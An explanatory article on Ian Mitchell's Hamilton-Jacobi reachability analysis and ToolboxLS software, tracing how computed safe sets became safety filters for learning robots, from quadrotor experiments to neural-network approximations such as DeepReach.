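# Ian M. Mitchell's reachability methods and their influence on safe learning-based control

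## What did Mitchell's method make it possible to compute?

Ian M. Mitchell is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) who studies how to keep aircraft, robots, powered wheelchairs and other moving machines out of danger. In the early 2000s, first at Stanford and then at UBC, he and his colleagues developed a way to compute all the situations in which an accident may already be unavoidable, and he released free software that computes them.

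Mitchell's method, a form of reachability analysis, works backwards from an accident to find every situation that could lead to it. Engineers usually check a design by simulation, which follows one course of events at a time, whereas a reachability computation handles whole sets of situations at once. Mitchell set out the method in his doctoral thesis, *Application of Level Set Methods to Control and Reachability Problems* (2002), where he warned that even a few million simulated runs might miss a rare unsafe case. Robotics researchers later used the results of these computations to supervise controllers that learn by trial and error.

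### States, disturbances and the failure set

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and the length of the list is the system's dimension. A drone that only moves up and down has a state of two numbers, its height and its vertical velocity. The dynamics give the state's rate of change, based on the current state, the controller's command, and the disturbance, which is everything that pushes the system outside the controller's command. Wind is a disturbance, and so are model errors that stay within a stated bound. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the drone, these are the states with a height of zero or less.

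Suppose the drone is falling at 2 m/s and full thrust gives it a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s² (an illustrative figure). Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the acceleration, which is 4/10, or 0.40 m. If a disturbance can take away up to 1.5 m/s², the drone has only 3.5 m/s² in the worst case and needs 4/7, or about 0.57 m, to stop. At a height of 0.50 m, it may well survive if the air is calm, but no command can guarantee that it will.

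Repeating the same calculation for every falling speed s gives the curve h = s²/7. The states below the curve, together with the failure set, form the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which the worst allowed disturbance can force a failure within a given time, whatever the controller does. Mitchell calls it the backward reachable set in his early papers. If the time is long enough for the tube to stop growing, the states outside it form the safe set. The value function gives, for each state, the smallest margin from failure that the drone will ever have if the controller and disturbance both play optimally. This margin is h − s²/7 for a falling drone and the current height for a hovering or rising one. For a drone at 0.50 m falling at 2 m/s, the value is −0.07 m, and the minus sign means the disturbance can force a crash.

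This example is easy because the right command is obvious. When two aircraft are turning towards or away from each other, the best turn for one depends on what the other does, and a stopping-distance formula no longer works.

### The game and its equation

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) treats the general problem as a game between two players. The system moves according to dx/dt = f(x, a, b), where x is the state. The controller chooses a to keep the state out of the failure set, and an imagined adversary chooses b to force it in. A function g(x) is zero or negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For the drone, g is the height. Using g gives the game a score. The 2017 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes this step as turning a "game of kind", which has only a winner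 and a loser, into a "game of degree".

The main theorem concerns a function v(x, t) that solves the equation

D_t v + min[0, H(x, D_x v)] = 0, with the terminal condition v(x, 0) = g(x),

in which

H(x, p) = max over a, then min over b, of p · f(x, a, b).

D_t v is the rate at which v changes with time, and D_x v is its gradient, the list of its slopes in each direction of the state space. Time runs from −T to 0, and the computation works backward from 0. When p is the gradient, p · f is the rate at which v changes as the state moves, so the Hamiltonian H is the best rate the controller can secure against the worst disturbance at that instant. According to the theorem, the backward reachable tube for a period of length τ is the set of states where v(x, −τ) is zero or less.

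For the drone, v starts equal to the height h, so its slopes in height and velocity are 1 and 0, and H equals the vertical velocity. If the drone is falling at speed s, H is −s, so v decreases as the computation steps back in time, and the tube grows. If the drone is rising, H is positive, so the minimum of H and zero is zero and v does not change. For a falling drone, v stops decreasing when it reaches h − s²/7. The slopes there are 1 and 2s/7, and full thrust against the full disturbance leaves an upward acceleration of 3.5 m/s², so H = −s + (2s/7) × 3.5 = 0.

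In general, v develops kinks, where its slope jumps and the equation has no solution in the ordinary sense. Mathematicians therefore use the viscosity solution, a continuous function that they can prove is the only suitable one.

The order of the max and the min lets the adversary react to the controller's present command but not foresee later ones. Mitchell and colleagues chose this order because, for safety, it is better to draw the tube too large than too small. The order makes no difference if command and disturbance enter the dynamics as separate terms, as they do for the drone. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that letting the adversary change an uncertain quantity at every instant can be far too pessimistic, because it treats an unknown but constant mass as one that can change abruptly.

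### Why the adversary may stop the clock

The minimum with zero is the least obvious part of the equation. Standard theory deals with games that have a terminal cost, where only the final state counts and the equation is D_t v + H = 0. For safety this gives wrong answers, because a trajectory can enter the failure set and leave again before the final moment. For example, suppose the drone starts a one-second game at 0.50 m, falling at 2 m/s. Under full thrust and the full disturbance, it sinks to −0.07 m after 0.57 seconds. Since the model contains no solid ground, the drone then climbs back to +0.25 m by the end, so the crash would count as a success in a terminal-cost game.

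The repair in the 2005 paper gives the adversary an extra input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole dynamics. At 1 the system moves normally, and at 0 it freezes. The adversary can now stop the drone at its lowest point and keep the score of −0.07. This creates no false dangers, because a slowed trajectory visits only states that the original trajectory would have visited. The adversary minimizes the product of the multiplier and H, so it picks 1 when H is negative and 0 when H is positive, which replaces H in the equation with min[0, H].

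*Differential Hybrid Games* (2015), a work on the logic of such games, reaches the same requirement independently and illustrates it with a race car. The car must keep moving forward and be inside a short goal zone when the game ends. If the opponent announces the end time in advance, the driver can choose a speed that puts the car in the zone at that time. If the opponent can instead stop the game at any moment, the opponent can win by stopping it before the car reaches the zone or after it has left.

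Mitchell (2020) reported in a footnote to *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* that André Platzer had found a circular step in the published proof, in one half of a lemma. The version in the 2002 thesis holds but makes a slightly weaker claim, with a strict inequality. The difference should matter only for states where v is exactly zero, so it has little practical effect.

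Mitchell and colleagues recommended the 2005 equation in place of two earlier formulations. In 2000, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry had applied the restriction to negative values only inside the failure set, which could make the solution discontinuous and therefore hard to compute accurately. Mitchell and Tomlin then tried taking the minimum as a separate step after solving the equation. This was efficient and worked numerically, but it could produce a wrong tube for some nonconvex problems, depending on the shape of the failure set or the Hamiltonian.

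Later papers often write the same idea as a variational inequality:

min{ D_t V + H(x, D_x V), g(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x).

Here V is defined as the lowest value of g along the whole trajectory under optimal play. Over a short step, that lowest value either occurs now, in which case V = g(x), or occurs later, in which case V follows the ordinary game equation. The inequality combines the two cases. *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009) similarly compares the worst value during a short interval with the value function afterwards in its proof, using maxima because its sign convention is reversed. When the dynamics do not change with time, V describes the same tube as Mitchell's v, whose formulation lets the adversary freeze the system at the worst moment instead of recording the lowest value of g.

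### Predecessors and rival methods

Much of the mathematics already existed. Mitchell and colleagues traced their approach to Rufus Isaacs, who calculated capture regions for pursuit games in the 1960s. The 2005 proof uses the freezing input to turn reachability into a terminal-cost game, then applies Evans and Souganidis's 1984 result that the value of such a game is the viscosity solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. John Lygeros had already proved the single-player version by a completely different method. In the preface to his thesis, Mitchell wrote that his work was based on Claire Tomlin's research on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and on the level set methods that Ronald Fedkiw taught him.

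Other methods could find the same sets. One computes the minimum time in which the adversary can force a failure. That function often jumps at the edge of the tube, where accuracy matters most, and it is constant outside, so a controller can't use it to tell whether a system that is still safe is approaching the tube. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics associated with Jean-Pierre Aubin, describes equivalent sets as "discriminating kernels". It is more general, since it can handle constraints on the state and some discontinuous dynamics, and it had numerical schemes that guarantee an overestimate or underestimate of the set. However, it located the boundary only to the resolution of the grid and also gave no information outside the tube. The advantage of the 2005 equation was that its solution was continuous and defined everywhere, and existing high-accuracy numerical methods applied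 to it directly.

### ToolboxLS

Those numerical methods are level set methods, which represent a moving boundary as the zero contour of a function stored on a grid. Mitchell implemented them in the Toolbox of Level Set Methods (ToolboxLS) for MATLAB. The user builds g from simple shapes. The function for a sphere is the distance from its centre minus its radius, and the function for the union of two shapes is the smaller of their two functions at each point.

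The program then repeats a cycle. At each grid point it estimates the slope of v from the left and from the right. Ordinary high-order formulas start to oscillate near a kink, so the most accurate option is a "weighted essentially non-oscillatory" scheme, which compares several estimates and relies on the smoothest ones where the function bends sharply. A Lax-Friedrichs formula combines the left slope p⁻ and the right slope p⁺ into one estimate of the Hamiltonian:

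Ĥ = H(x, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) − ½ α · (p⁺ − p⁻).

The last term stabilizes the computation by adding a little artificial smoothing, and α measures how strongly H changes with the slope. The program replaces Ĥ by zero wherever Ĥ is positive and takes a time step with a Runge-Kutta method, a standard way of integrating differential equations. The time step must be small in proportion to the grid spacing.

The user must supply H and a bound for α, and mistakes in either can affect safety. In the manual, *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods version 1.0*, Mitchell (2004) warned that too small an α can make the computation unstable, while too large an α rounds off sharp corners and may make the tube too small. Missing the worst disturbance when calculating H also shrinks the tube.

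Version 1.0 of the toolbox appeared in July 2004 and version 1.1 in June 2007. A bug-fix release, 1.1.1, runs on MATLAB versions from 2012, according to the project page, *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods*. The licence allows free noncommercial use. In *The Flexible, Extensible and Efficient Toolbox of Level Set Methods*, Mitchell (2007) explained that he wrote it because advanced schemes were so hard to implement that researchers struggled to reproduce each other's results. UBC's *Ian Mitchell* page describes the toolbox as the first public high-accuracy solver of its kind to work in any number of dimensions. However, memory and time grow exponentially with dimension, and the practical limit in 2005 was four or five dimensions. The approach is still in use, and *LevelSetPy* (2025) solves the same class of equations on graphics processors.

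### How accurate is the result?

The main test was the game of two identical vehicles, a pursuer and an evader that move at the same constant speed and can only choose how fast to turn. Measured from the evader, the pursuer's position and heading make a state of three numbers:

dx₁/dt = −v_a + v_b cos x₃ + a x₂
dx₂/dt = v_b sin x₃ − a x₁
dx₃/dt = b − a

Here v_a and v_b are the speeds of the evader and pursuer, and a and b are their turn rates. A. W. Merz had solved this game analytically in 1972 with the pursuer at the centre, and Mitchell reworked the solution to put the evader there. This gave him points known to lie on the true boundary, where a perfect computation would return v = 0.

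*Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) used 238,597 such points, with both speeds at 5, turn rates of at most 1 and a collision distance of 5. As the grid became finer, from 50 to 159 cells along the longest side, the average error fell from 2.5% to 1.1% of a cell. The maximum error fell from 0.45 to 0.21 in absolute terms, but rose from 0.9 to 1.3 cells because the cells shrank faster. A simpler first-order scheme had a maximum error of more than two cells, mainly because it blurred the sharp edge of the tube. The small errors are good evidence that the code solves the equation correctly, since they are measured against an independent exact solution. Few problems of this type have an exact solution, so Mitchell proposed the game again in 2020 as a benchmark for other people's algorithms.

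A second test, which Mitchell and colleagues summarised in the 2005 paper, used recorded air traffic. Controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. For each pair of aircraft, the researchers set up two games, with each aircraft in turn as the threat, and checked whether one had entered the other's precomputed tube. In one case, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the tube of a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco, and the controller resolved the conflict by ordering the second aircraft to descend. Over about 1,600 cases from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada, the method caught every potential conflict and raised only three false alarms, even though it treats every other pilot as an opponent. The test covered only detection, and the method did not steer any aircraft.

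Neither test guarantees that the computed tube contains the true one, a limitation that Mitchell and colleagues stated themselves. The theorem describes the exact solution of the equation, but the program is designed to approximate that solution as accurately as possible, and its error may make the tube too large or too small. If the program put the drone's boundary at 0.55 m instead of 0.57 m, a drone at 0.56 m would count as safe when it is not. A user can add a margin by treating small positive values of v as unsafe. In the two-vehicle test, a margin of two grid cells would have covered the largest error, but for a new system without a known solution, the user has to judge how large the margin should be.

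## How does a reachability computation keep a learning robot from crashing?

Once a computer has worked out a value function, it can use that function to supervise any other controller, even one whose next command nobody can predict. Reinforcement learning produces such controllers. The learner tries commands, receives a score and shifts towards the commands that scored well, so its early behaviour can be very bad. This does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot may wreck itself before it has learned anything. The learning method itself doesn't prevent this. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the guarantees that come with different methods, and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the system.

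Robotics researchers long avoided the problem by making failure harmless. They kept a trained pilot ready to take over a helicopter, drove a car on an empty test track, or flew a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) inside a net. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) object that these arrangements rarely transfer to other settings and that handing control to a human pilot is a notorious source of accidents.

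### Wrapping the learner

Gillula's Stanford thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (2013), which Claire Tomlin supervised, placed the learner inside a second controller based on reachability. The outer controller passes on the learner's commands while the state is inside the safe set and takes over at the boundary. This is enough because a physical state changes continuously, so it cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary. Engineers call this kind of supervisor a safety filter. It is "least restrictive" if it allows every command inside the safe set and imposes the safest command only at the boundary.

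Gillula tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller balances it, and then on a real quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle in its field of view while learning a model of how the vehicle moved. The quadrotor failed if it lost sight of the vehicle, whose unknown but bounded motion was treated as the disturbance. Xiao (2016), in *A Literature Review of Learning and Optimization Methods Applied to Quadrotor Control*, considers this a fair test because hovering higher was safer but gave the learner less information. Gillula compared the combined controller with one that only learned and one that only stayed safe. According to Xiao, the combined controller kept the safety-only controller's guarantee and still learned the vehicle's dynamics.

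The method's weak point was that the designer had to fix the disturbance bound in advance. Under a bound of 1.5 m/s², the falling drone from the previous section, at 0.50 m and sinking at 2 m/s, counts as unsafe. But if the true disturbance never exceeds 0.5 m/s², the drone can stop within 0.44 m, so the filter forbids a safe state. If the bound is too small, the filter can allow unsafe states, and the guarantee no longer applies to the real machine.

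Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, let the robot estimate the disturbance bound itself. Their iterated version models the worst disturbance separately for different states, updates that model during operation, and periodically recomputes the safe set while reinforcement learning continues. They used it to learn an altitude controller on a flying quadrotor, and the learned controller outperformed their hand-tuned one.

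A robot that estimates its own bound on the disturbance can get it wrong, especially early on, when it has little data. In *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (2014), Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues therefore combined a statistical model of the disturbance with a check, during operation, on whether the model still fitted. Fisac and colleagues developed this into a general framework and gave the theory behind it.

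### The switching rule and the learned bound

The framework starts from the least-restrictive rule. With V as the value function, the robot executes

the learner's command, if V(x) > 0;
the safest command a*(x), otherwise.

The safest command is the one that makes V rise fastest, or fall slowest, against the worst disturbance within the bound:

a*(x) = the a that maximizes the minimum over b of D_x V · f(x, a, b).

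The computer stores V and a* as tables, so applying the rule takes only a look-up. The rule does not depend on how the learner works, so the learner may be of any type and may change its behaviour at any time.

In Mitchell's formulation, an adversary can choose a new disturbance at every instant. Fisac and colleagues instead assume that the disturbance is an unknown but fixed function of the state, b(x). For example, a quadrotor gets extra lift near the floor, and the amount depends on its height. A robot can learn such a function because it can use measurements at one height to estimate the disturbance at nearby heights.

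The tool for this is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a bell curve for the function's value at every point. The robot measures its acceleration, subtracts what the model predicts for the command it gave, and treats the remainder as a noisy sample of b at that state. The bell curves become narrow near states that the robot has visited and stay wide elsewhere. For each point on the grid, the program then takes the interval

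[mean − z × standard deviation, mean + z × standard deviation]

as the disturbance bound, where z sets the level of confidence. For a single disturbance and 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Suppose the process puts the disturbance at −0.2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.15 (illustrative figures). The interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.1, so the solver plans for a loss of 0.5 m/s² at that state.

The 95% applies to each state separately. The chance that the bound holds at every state is lower, possibly much lower, so a guarantee that needed the bound to be right everywhere would provide little assurance.

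### Why one level set is enough

Earlier work required the bound to be correct everywhere, or at least everywhere outside the failure set. Fisac and colleagues proved that a much weaker condition is enough. Their argument uses the whole value function, while the usual analysis uses only its zero contour.

Once the computation has converged, V no longer changes with time, so at every state with V ≥ 0 some command keeps V from falling under every disturbance within the bound. For any level α ≥ 0, the system can leave the region where V ≥ α only by crossing the contour where V = α. If the bound is correct everywhere on that contour, the safest command keeps V from falling there, and the system stays in the region even if the bound is wrong elsewhere.

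For the falling drone, V = h − s²/7, so the contour for α = 0.2 m is the curve h = 0.2 + s²/7, whose lowest point is a hover 0.2 m above the floor. Even if the model is badly wrong within 10 cm of the floor, the safest command will keep the drone out of that region, provided the model is right along the curve and the drone starts above it.

The robot has to judge from its data whether the bound holds on any contour, and if so on which one, because the theorem establishes neither.

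### A global test and a local one

Fisac and colleagues developed two ways to make this judgement. In the global test, the robot uses all its measurements so far to compute the probability that the bound holds along at least one contour of V between zero and its current value. If this probability drops to a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over, even deep inside the safe set. The robot stays safe for all time if such a contour exists, so the threshold is a lower limit on the probability of permanent safety.

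Nobody can evaluate this probability exactly, because each contour contains infinitely many points. Sampling the contours helps only a little, because the available numerical methods can handle joint probabilities for only about 25 points in total. Testing each contour separately and keeping the best result allows about 25 points per contour but underestimates the probability. Even this method was too slow for many robots to run in flight, so Fisac and colleagues used only the local test in their flights.

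The local test uses only the present state x. It computes λ(x), the probability that the disturbance there lies within the bound the solver used. In the example above, λ begins at 0.95. If new measurements move the estimate from −0.2 to −0.45 m/s² and the standard deviation stays the same, most of the bell curve's lower half falls outside the old interval and λ drops to about 0.62. With a threshold of, say, 0.8, the safe controller would take over. The test requires only one short formula, but it supports a much weaker claim, that with probability at least λ, V will not fall at this moment. It establishes nothing definite about the states that come next. Fisac and colleagues call it a useful heuristic, which becomes a full guarantee only if a sound contour exists.

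### Three flights

The experiments used two commercial quadrotors, a Pelican and the lighter Hummingbird. The safety model had two state variables, height and vertical velocity, and the failure set was everything below the floor or above a ceiling at 2.8 m. The team measured the effect of thrust by standing each vehicle on a scale and recording how much the reading fell as the motors sped up. They computed the safe sets with ToolboxLS.

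In the first flight the Pelican had to learn to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. The team set all the learner's weights to zero, so its first action was to switch off the thrust, and the vehicle dropped. They fixed the disturbance bound at ±1.5 m/s² and left the Gaussian process and the confidence test inactive. When the falling vehicle reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the ground. For a while the learner repeatedly let the vehicle sink, and the filter stopped it each time. At about 40 seconds the learner climbed towards its target. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the reference, the filter was intervening only during steep descents, and the vehicle never crashed. Starting with a useless controller made this a demanding test of the switching rule, because a competent one would have rarely needed the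 filter.

The second flight added the other components. The Pelican started with hand-tuned weights and the same ±1.5 m/s² bound, gathered data for 10 seconds, and computed a new bound and safe set in roughly 2 seconds. The new set was too permissive because the Gaussian process had too little data. Soon after the switch, the vehicle measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, its local confidence dropped, and the safe controller repeatedly overrode the reference as it led down towards the floor. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, lay between the first two. With it the vehicle resumed its task, and loss of confidence caused no more interventions. The flight path eventually left the original cautious set, but it always stayed inside the set the computation finally settled on, even before that set had been computed, because the confidence test compensated for the inaccurate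 model.

For the third flight, the team put a fan on the ground, aimed at the Hummingbird and tilted slightly upwards, so that it affected the vehicle more at lower heights. The vehicle was following a slow wave, with a bound of ±2 m/s² that comfortably covered its normal model error. The team switched the fan on at about 45 seconds. The stabilizing controllers had to work harder against the sideways wind, which disturbed the vertical motion in a way the model did not include. Without the confidence test, the vehicle hit the ground several times, even though the least-restrictive filter was running. With the test, it detected the mismatch, backed away and avoided the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

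This pair of runs is the most informative result in the paper, because it separates the effect of the filter from that of the check on the filter's assumptions. It also goes beyond the theory, which assumes that the disturbance at a given state stays the same, because turning on the fan changed the disturbance. The fan's placement probably helped, since the wind was stronger lower down and the vehicle met weaker wind first, while it still had room to retreat. The check could fail in a sudden gust near the floor, because it reacts only to disturbances that the vehicle has already felt.

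### What limits the result

The flights show that the components work together on a small problem. A separate on-board controller handled sideways motion and balance, which left the safety analysis with two state variables. Motion-capture cameras around the room supplied the vehicle's state, so the experiments did not test what happens when a robot must estimate its position from its own imperfect sensors. The confidence figures also depend on the Gaussian process's assumptions, such as how smoothly the disturbance varies across states. If those assumptions are wrong, a reported confidence of 95% may be inaccurate.

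The number of dimensions is a harder limit, since both the Gaussian process and the grid require a lot of computation in higher dimensions. For this reason, Akametalu (2018), who developed these methods further in the Berkeley thesis *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used only examples with two to four dimensions.

### Chattering, and smoother filters

Another criticism is that the switching rule can cause chattering, a rapid alternation between the filter and the learner. In the first flight, the filter commanded full thrust near the boundary, which pushed the vehicle back inside the safe set. The learner then regained control and let it sink again. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe chattering as a general weakness of switching filters, one that appears whenever the main controller keeps steering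 toward the boundary.

Chattering made the motion erratic and slowed the learning. The Pelican's algorithm could learn only from the results of its own commands, and during an intervention the safety controller's commands replaced them. Akametalu and colleagues had already included safety in the score that the learner is trained to improve, which encourages it to stay away from the boundary. But this works only once the learner has improved, and it requires access to the score.

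The other remedy is to change the filter so that it begins to correct early and gently. This is what a control barrier function does. It is a function V of the state, positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary, for which some available command always satisfies

rate of change of V ≥ −γV,

where γ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of V on the right.) The margin may shrink, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as the margin does. At each moment the filter looks for the command closest to the one requested that still meets this condition. If the command enters the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that a computer can solve in real time.

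The falling drone's value function can serve as the barrier function. In this example, γ is 2 per second, the drone is sinking at 2 m/s, and the disturbance is at its full 1.5 m/s². The table lists the minimum upward acceleration each filter requires, before the disturbance is subtracted. Full thrust provides 5 m/s².

| Height | Margin V | Switching filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.43 m | no demand | 0 m/s² |
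| 1.00 m | 0.43 m | no demand | 3.5 m/s² |
| 0.57 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

At 2 m the barrier filter only prevents the drone from falling faster, and it raises the thrust smoothly to full by 0.57 m. But it also restricts the learner well inside the safe set, where the switching filter would not intervene. A larger γ makes the correction later and more abrupt.

Fisac and colleagues considered making only the smallest necessary correction at the boundary, but they preferred the safest command because it adds the most margin in case the model is wrong. A smooth filter gives up some of that margin.

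The main difficulty with barrier functions is finding one. Wang and colleagues note that no universal recipe exists, that limits on the available commands complicate the design, and that a valid function often describes a smaller safe set than necessary. Reachability does have a recipe, and it yields the largest safe set. Researchers have therefore joined the two in the control barrier-value function, which solves the variational inequality from the previous section with one added term:

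min{ D_t V + H(x, D_x V) + γV, g(x) − V } = 0.

Setting γ = 0 gives the earlier equation. A positive γ builds the barrier condition into the solution, so a quadratic program can use the solution directly.

Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, tested such a filter on a real car. A human driver tried to race around an oval with 20 m straights and bends of 12 m radius, while the filter adjusted the steering and motor torque to keep the car within the track edges. The filter intervened little on the straights. It cut the torque by more than 1,200 Nm before the bends, slowing the car from 13.5 m/s to 9.7 m/s, and changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians near the edges. The car stayed on the track, and each correction took about 3 milliseconds to compute. In one bend the driver steered too little,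 and when the driver's commands were simulated without the filter, the car ran off the outer edge.

The experiment shows the filter braking early on a fast and difficult system, which a filter that waits for the boundary would not do. It did not include a switching filter for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much chattering the smooth version removes. The filter also had weaker assurances than the quadrotor's. The car's model had no disturbance term, and its eight state variables were too many for a grid, so a neural network approximated the value function. Dallas and colleagues reported that these networks still had a failure rate of 0.08 after longer training.

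## What can be done when the system is too large for a grid?

A grid solver stores one number for every combination of state values, so each extra state variable multiplies the memory and computation needed. With 101 points along each axis, a system with three state variables needs about a million grid points, and a system with six needs about 10¹². At 8 bytes per number, one copy of the six-variable value function fills 8.5 terabytes. The eight-variable racing car from the previous section would need about 10,000 times as much memory.

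### Faster solvers and smaller problems

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is a tutorial that introduces newcomers to the theory, the software and the known remedies for systems too large for a grid. It explains how to adapt one equation to different questions, such as whether a system can fail at any time or only at the final moment, and whether it can reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. An appendix works through an example with a simple car in helperOC, an add-on for ToolboxLS that still requires the user to work out the Hamiltonian, H, by hand.

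Newer solvers run the same kind of computation faster. BEACLS, which Ken Tanabe wrote in C++, can run on a graphics processor, and so can *LevelSetPy*, which is written in Python, the language of most machine-learning software. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) cites another, hj_reachability, which uses the numerical library JAX. None of these solvers reduces the number of grid points. With 101 points per axis, a program that runs a hundred times faster can handle about one more dimension in the same time, but the extra dimension takes a hundred times the memory.

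Splitting a system into smaller parts can save far more computation. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor that stays close to hovering. Four variables describe its motion along each horizontal axis (position, velocity, tilt and rate of tilt), and two describe its vertical motion. These three groups of variables don't affect one another, so the solver can treat the model as two four-dimensional problems and one two-dimensional problem. With about 50 grid points per variable, this reduces the total from roughly 10¹⁷ points to 12 million.

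The split gives the exact safe set only if each part is self-contained, meaning that the rates of change inside it depend on no variable outside it. The parts may still share variables. The failure set must also be describable part by part. This is possible when the quadrotor has to stay inside a box, because the box sets a separate limit on each axis, but not when it has to avoid a round pillar, because how far it may go along one axis then depends on its position along the other.

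Solving one of the four-dimensional parts took 1.6 hours on a 2015 laptop. When the wind estimate changed, Herbert and colleagues restarted the solver from the old value function instead of g, which cut the update to 11 minutes. Adding a first pass on a coarse grid cut it to 42 seconds. Earlier proofs had shown that such a restart converges either to the exact safe set or to a smaller one. In simulated flights, a full ten-dimensional update took 207 seconds on average. Fisac and colleagues had earlier made such updates in flight, but with only two state variables.

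When a system splits only approximately into smaller parts, the solver can treat a variable that links two parts as a worst-case disturbance. The computed tube may then be larger than the true one, but not smaller. For linear systems, the Hopf formula turns computing the value at any chosen state into an optimization problem that needs no grid. Nonlinear systems whose parts interact strongly remain difficult.

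### Replacing the grid with a neural network

The 2017 tutorial also mentioned early attempts to approximate the value function with a neural network. These attempts had worked in two and three dimensions, but nobody knew how well they would scale or what guarantees they could support. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, applied the idea in ten dimensions. Their network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. It has three hidden layers of 512 units and fewer than a million adjustable weights, a number that hardly depends on the dimension.

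Training a network usually requires examples with known answers, which nobody has for a large system. DeepReach instead measures how badly the network's current guess violates the equation. At each step the program draws about 65,000 random states and adds up two penalties:

|V(x, 0) − g(x)|, at the terminal time only, and
w · |min{ D_t V + H(x, D_x V), g(x) − V }|, where w is a fixed weight.

The second penalty is the size of the left side of the variational inequality, which is zero everywhere for the true value function. The first penalty is needed because some wrong functions also satisfy the inequality, including any constant lower than g. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the sum of the two penalties.

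The falling drone shows how training can work without a known answer. Its true value function is h − s²/7. Suppose the network has instead learned h − s²/10, which ignores the disturbance. At a falling speed of 2 m/s, H is then −2 + 0.4 × 3.5 = −0.6, so the minimum is also −0.6. The penalty, for w = 1, is 0.6, and training pushes the network away from this function. The penalty for the true function is zero.

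Because H depends on the slopes of V, the network has to get the slopes right as well as the values. The most common type of unit, the ReLU, produces functions made of linear pieces, so the slope is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin instead used sine functions, whose derivatives are also smooth. On the two-vehicle game, ReLU and two other common choices gave a mean squared error about ten times as large as sine did. The slopes also need to be accurate after training, because a safety filter uses them to choose the safest command.

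Training works backwards in time, like the grid solver. The program first trains the network on the terminal condition alone. It then gradually extends the range of times it samples, so that each stage builds on values at later times that are already roughly right.

Training on the two-vehicle game took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. The learned tube differed by 0.43% in volume from one that Bansal and Tomlin computed with ToolboxLS on a grid of 101 points per axis. They then described the same game by the separate positions and headings of both vehicles, which doubles the dimension to six without changing the answer. Training took 17 hours, and the error barely changed. This is a good check of the network's accuracy but an easy test of scaling, because the function to be learned is no more complicated than before. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to overcome the growth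 with dimension in general.

DeepReach took 20 hours to solve a nine-dimensional game with two evaders and one pursuer. It found dangerous positions that are missed by the usual shortcut of computing a tube for each pair of vehicles and combining the results. In these positions, an evader can escape the pursuer only by running into the other evader. In a simulation from one such position, the pursuer made the two evaders collide despite their best efforts. When the pursuer started just outside the dangerous region, they narrowly escaped. A ten-dimensional problem, in which two cars must pass each other around a stranded vehicle, took 25 hours. The results for both problems are plausible, but their error hasn't been measured because there is no grid solution to compare them with.

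Bansal and Tomlin acknowledged that the network "will inevitably make prediction error", which makes theoretical guarantees difficult. In *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023), Wang and Wu trained a similar network on a nine-dimensional collision problem and simulated trajectories from 100,000 random states. For about 19% of the states, the simulated outcome differed from the network's prediction. The study was small, and the figure includes safe states marked as unsafe, but it is much higher than 0.43%.

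### What can be certified about a learned tube?

A low average error does not rule out a large error at some state. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) look for such errors without knowing the true tube. The learned value function determines a controller, so they can test the function by simulating the controller. Let δ be the highest learned value of any state from which the controller fails. Every state with a learned value above δ must then be safe, because the controller does not fail from there.

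Finding δ exactly is too hard, so the program estimates it by sampling. It simulates a batch of random starting states from the supposed safe set, raises the threshold to the highest value among those that crashed, and repeats until a whole batch survives. The batch size N must satisfy

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1).

Lin and Bansal chose ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires sampling 75,683 states. Except with negligible probability β, at most a fraction ε of the remaining set, or one state in a thousand, is then unsafe. For three cars in nine dimensions, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. Of a further million simulated starts, five led to a collision.

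This assurance is probabilistic and considerably weaker than the exact equation's guarantee. It covers only a limited time, a system without disturbances, and starting states drawn at random. A learner that keeps steering towards the boundary, as the one on the Pelican quadrotor did, does not visit states at random, so it may reach the unsafe ones far more often than once in a thousand.

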